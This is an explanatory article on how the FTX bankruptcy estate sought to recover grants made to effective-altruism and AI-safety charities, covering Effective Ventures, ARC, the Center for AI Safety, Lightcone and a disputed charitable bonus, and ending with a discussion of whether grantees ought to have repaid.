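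By the time the examiner reported, the estate had collected about $70 million without suing anyone. FTX gave about $190 million to philanthropic causes from 2021 on, according to *FTX, golden geese, and the widow's mite*, an essay by someone who had received a small grant. If the two figures cover the same gifts, the estate got back more than a third of the money. Each group's outcome depended largely on how much it had received and how much of that it had already spent.

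### Groups that repaid their grants

Effective Ventures repaid all $26,786,503 it had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. It consisted of two linked charities, one American and one British, that housed effective-altruism projects such as the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours.

The American charity paid $22.54 million of this. It had also received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, which the estate agreed not to pursue. A commenter on the forum who went through the court papers thought the charity probably had no workable defence for the 2022 payments but a good one for those from 2018, because they were more than four years old when FTX filed for bankruptcy and Alameda may still have been solvent when it made them. If so, the estate gave up little by not pursuing the earlier money. The settlement also barred the estate from demanding more information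 from the American charity, but not from the British one.

The American charity had passed some of its FTX money on to other groups. When the estate asked the court to approve the settlement, it said that suing the many smaller recipients would be uneconomical and that those recipients might have extra defences. The commenter took "extra defences" to mean the protection for later recipients who gave value in good faith. Those groups also benefited from the repayment, because an estate can recover the same transfer only once.

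The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, gave a much lower figure, $4,246,503, in its report on Effective Ventures. The Commission was looking only at the British charity, and the two payments add up exactly to the total in the charity's own announcement, so the report doesn't contradict the announcement, as Habryka had asked whether it did. The Commission also said that the charity had acted on independent legal advice in deciding to settle, told the regulator afterwards, and negotiated without its involvement.

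Some of the repayment may have come from donors unconnected to FTX. Robinson (2023), in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*, said that all of the repayment was either FTX's own money or money that the original donors had agreed could go towards the settlement. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of effective-altruism groups, was paying, but Effective Ventures did not name the donors. It promised that new donations would not go to the estate, which mattered because its projects were raising money at the time.

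Effective Ventures also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. The firm held dozens of interviews, read tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no sign that staff, trustees or project leaders had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures did not publish the full findings, so outsiders cannot check them. Robinson acknowledged that whether people had known of the fraud was not the only concern. He announced that the projects would become independent organisations over the next year or two, partly because the events of 2022 had shown the drawbacks of keeping so many of them in one legal structure.

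Soon after the collapse, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems act in line with human interests, decided to return the $1.25 million grant it had received from the FTX Foundation in 2022. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the money aside until it was clear how to return it, and in 2024 it reported that it had paid the estate, after deducting legal and administrative expenses.

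ARC said returning its FTX grant was a particularly easy decision because it had not spent most of the money and other supporters were willing to fill the gap. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to ARC of the same amount, $1.25 million over two years, though it did not describe this as a replacement.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university research on threats to humanity's survival, also negotiated a settlement with the estate over returning its FTX money. Outside effective altruism, the news organisation ProPublica agreed in November 2023 to return a grant from the Bankman-Fried family's foundation for reporting on pandemic preparedness. It had promised to do so a year earlier.

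### The request for the Center for AI Safety's records

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, received at least $6.5 million from FTX between May and September 2022. It is best known for a May 2023 statement, signed by several AI executives, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The center refused the estate's request to account for the money voluntarily. According to the estate's court filing, as reported in PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023), a phone call in August 2023 and emails in early October did not resolve the matter, and the center did not answer a formal request on 10 October.

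On 25 October the estate asked the court for permission to subpoena the center for information about the payments and any contracts behind them, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). Estates usually make such requests under Bankruptcy Rule 2004, which lets a judge order almost anyone to produce documents or answer questions about a debtor's affairs. The estate does not have to sue first or show that the recipient did anything wrong. It can use the answers, such as which company paid and how much money is left, to decide whether a lawsuit is worth bringing.

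The request was therefore neither a demand for repayment nor an accusation of fraud. The press did not report on the dispute after the motion was filed. The center may have repaid some of the money without any announcement, since the court's procedures let the estate settle smaller claims without publishing the terms.

### The lawsuit over Lightcone's grants

On 13 May 2024 five FTX companies sued the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, along with Lightcone Infrastructure and a related property company. Lightcone, which was legally a project of CFAR, runs the discussion site LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where many AI safety researchers publish. The estate also sued a separate corporation that Habryka had set up under the Lightcone name, but he said it had never done anything except receive $50 into its bank account.

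The complaint covered about $4.9 million, according to a copy of a news article on Longterm Wiki, and listed six transfers between 3 March and 3 October 2022. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* reported that the estate claimed the money had helped to buy the Rose Garden Inn, a former hotel in Berkeley that Lightcone turned into a conference centre.

Habryka disputed this account. He said that Lightcone had received about $4 million in grants and had spent nearly all of it by the time FTX collapsed, mostly on shared offices for researchers and on the two websites. The other $1 million was FTX's deposit for the hotel purchase, which a title company was holding. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, a week before the bankruptcy filing, and the deposit was due to go back to FTX just as the people who would have handled it were leaving. By Habryka's account, the title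 company could not reach the FTX company that had paid the deposit, and Lightcone later tried to put the title company in touch with the estate.

The complaint partly supports his account. It describes a $20 million loan to Lightcone, from a company owned by the software investor Jaan Tallinn, to buy and renovate the hotel. If the loan covered the full price, FTX's deposit helped to secure the deal but did not pay for the building. If the title company still held the deposit, which should have been simple to check, the estate's claim would have shrunk by about a fifth.

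Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000 to resolve the $4 million in grants, or about 17.5 cents per dollar. Habryka said this was a large share of Lightcone's assets and more than it had left unspent or uncommitted when FTX failed. He said the estate refused and made no counter-offer.

The estate may have had a good reason to refuse. A forum commenter asked whether the offer would also have ended the claims against CFAR and the property company. If so, Lightcone's own lack of money would have been a weak argument for a low settlement. Habryka declined to answer because he feared giving up legal privilege.

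He admitted that Lightcone had ignored some of the estate's letters in 2023, as the complaint alleged. He had spent months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer, and those he interviewed advised him to wait, advice he later thought was mistaken. Lightcone had also run out of money early that year. It asked its two largest funders for money to return to FTX's creditors, but Open Philanthropy declined and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts.

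In June 2024 the two sides agreed to give the defendants more time to respond. PacerMonitor's record of the case ends in early July and shows no ruling or settlement. Lightcone continued to operate. In a later fundraising appeal, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka described it as the main provider of infrastructure for people working on AI safety.

Judging by the lawsuit, a group was better off keeping FTX's money than quickly spending it on the intended work. ARC could return its grant without harming its research, but Lightcone had spent its grants as agreed and faced a claim for several times what it had in the bank.

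### Small grants and unpaid promises

Many people with small grants never heard from a court. The estate had little reason to pursue them, since its lead law firm charged up to $2,165 an hour for a partner's time. One grantee's unspent $6,000 would have paid for less than three hours. Most of them could stop worrying once the deadline for suing passed in November 2024. A grantee in New Zealand still planned to wait out that country's six-year limit, but doubted that the estate would hire local lawyers over a modest grant.

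Researchers whose promised grants never arrived were in a weak position to claim the money from the estate. The promises generally came from the FTX Foundation, which was not a debtor in the bankruptcy, and a promise to make a gift is often not legally binding. Some US courts enforce a pledge if the recipient relied on it, for instance by hiring staff, but a researcher would still have had to show why FTX's companies owed money that their charity had promised.

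### The bonus that was payable to charity

Ross Rheingans-Yoo was in a better position because FTX had promised him a donation as part of his pay. Bankman-Fried recruited him, a former Jane Street trader, in 2022 to help with FTX's giving. A shared online document set his bonus at no less than $1 million, half in cash and half as a donation to a charity of his choice, according to *FTX, Dead for 3 Years, Donates $650,000*, an article by jk from the crypto outlet Odaily. That September Bankman-Fried awarded him $650,000 in cash and another $650,000 for any effective-altruist charity he wanted.

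FTX paid $375,000 of the cash before it collapsed, and Rheingans-Yoo claimed the remaining $275,000 from the estate, as BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported. He also claimed the $650,000 donation, which he had not yet assigned to a charity when FTX filed for bankruptcy. The bankruptcy court ruled that he was entitled to it.

He first chose Manifold for Charity, the charitable arm of a prediction-market company. The FTX Recovery Trust objected that he sat on the charity's board and would control the money, and that the estate was trying to recover earlier payments from Manifold. Those were reasonable concerns about that charity. In September 2025 he called the trust's opposition a "vendetta" and asked the court to impose sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Fights to Give Bonus to Effective Altruist Group* (2025).

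Rheingans-Yoo offered to send the money instead to 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit that promotes trials in which volunteers agree to be infected so researchers can test vaccines faster. This removed the conflict of interest, but the trust still objected. It argued that the court's order referred to "the" charity driven by effective altruism rather than "any" such charity, so he had already used his one choice. Part of Levine's finance column *FTX Does Some Effective Altruism* (2026) covers this dispute over the word "the".

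Chief Judge Owens rejected the trust's argument on 20 January 2026. She said that it had "absolutely no credible basis whatsoever" for opposing the change and that the dispute had harmed the estate, Rheingans-Yoo and the court. She also granted his request for sanctions (Sullivan, 2026, *FTX Trust Hit With Sanctions After Ch. 11 Donation Fight Loss*). The trust filed notice of appeal two days later (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay*), and the case went to the federal district court in Delaware. No decision from that court had been reported by early December 2026.

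FTX had never paid the $650,000. Rheingans-Yoo was a creditor asking the estate to pay what it owed him, so the trust did not have to prove a fraudulent transfer and would simply have kept the money if it had won. Several reports wrongly called this a clawback, including Perera (2025), *FTX Trust Fights To Claw Back $650K Charity Donation*, and Lever (2026), *FTX Trust To Appeal Loss On Ch. 11 Charity Claim Dispute*.

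In July 2023 the estate brought a clawback suit against Rheingans-Yoo, Nicholas Beckstead (the FTX Foundation's chief executive) and others over about $71.5 million, most of which had gone to life-science companies. The estate says the payments were meant to win Bankman-Fried influence and that nobody valued the companies independently. Rheingans-Yoo says he analysed each investment carefully and knew nothing of the fraud. The complaint does not allege that he or Beckstead knew of it, as *Jason's Shortform* pointed out on the forum. The suit was still going on in early 2026.

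### Whether grantees should have returned the money

The case for returning a grant is simplest when the charity still has the money. FTX's customers did not choose to give it away, and a charity that keeps it after learning of the fraud is choosing to fund its work at their expense. Good intentions do not change this, since a charity would not expect to keep a stolen car just because it used the car to deliver meals.

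A charity that has spent its grant holds nothing that belongs to FTX's customers. It can repay only by cutting other work or asking other donors to cover part of the loss from a fraud they had no part in. Repaying may also leave it worse off than if it had never received the grant, if it hired people or signed leases because of the money. FTX's employees and suppliers could keep their pay because they had given FTX something in return. Grantees had also done the work they were paid for, but that work benefited the public rather than FTX.

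Habryka called bankruptcy law "kind of broken" in its treatment of nonprofits and suggested extending the 1998 protection for gifts from individual donors to cover gifts from companies and foundations. A commenter replied that this would not help against a claim of actual fraud. The commenter also argued that a much shorter period for reclaiming gifts would be unsafe, because it would encourage the owners of a failing company to give its money to their favourite causes before creditors could reach it. All of Lightcone's transfers took place within about seven months. The commenter also raised fairness, since a charity that had spent its grant got at least some value for its mission, while the victims got nothing.

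That supports asking such a charity to return part of the money, based on what it can afford, but not necessarily all of it. The sums mattered far more to the charities than to the customers. Recovering all $190 million of FTX's giving would have added less than two cents to each dollar of customers' claims. That small benefit doesn't make it right to keep other people's money, but it is a reason not to close a working charity to recover it.

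The prospect of full repayment somewhat weakened the case for returning grants. In 2022 and most of 2023, however, customers expected to lose much of their money, so returning a grant then would have reduced a real loss. ARC had said it might change its mind if creditors unexpectedly recovered everything, but it returned its grant in 2024, when the estate already expected to repay customers in full.

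There was a good reason to return the grants. Customers' claims were valued at prices on the date FTX filed for bankruptcy, which left many with less than their coins had since become worth (Fortune, 2025). The larger customers are also still owed interest, so a grant returned now could help them.

Once the estate has paid that interest, returned grants would do little for customers, so a grantee uneasy about the money would have little moral reason to send it to the estate. One small grantee, whom the estate had never sued, waited until the deadline had passed, then split the whole grant between GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor people, and a fund for other global charities.
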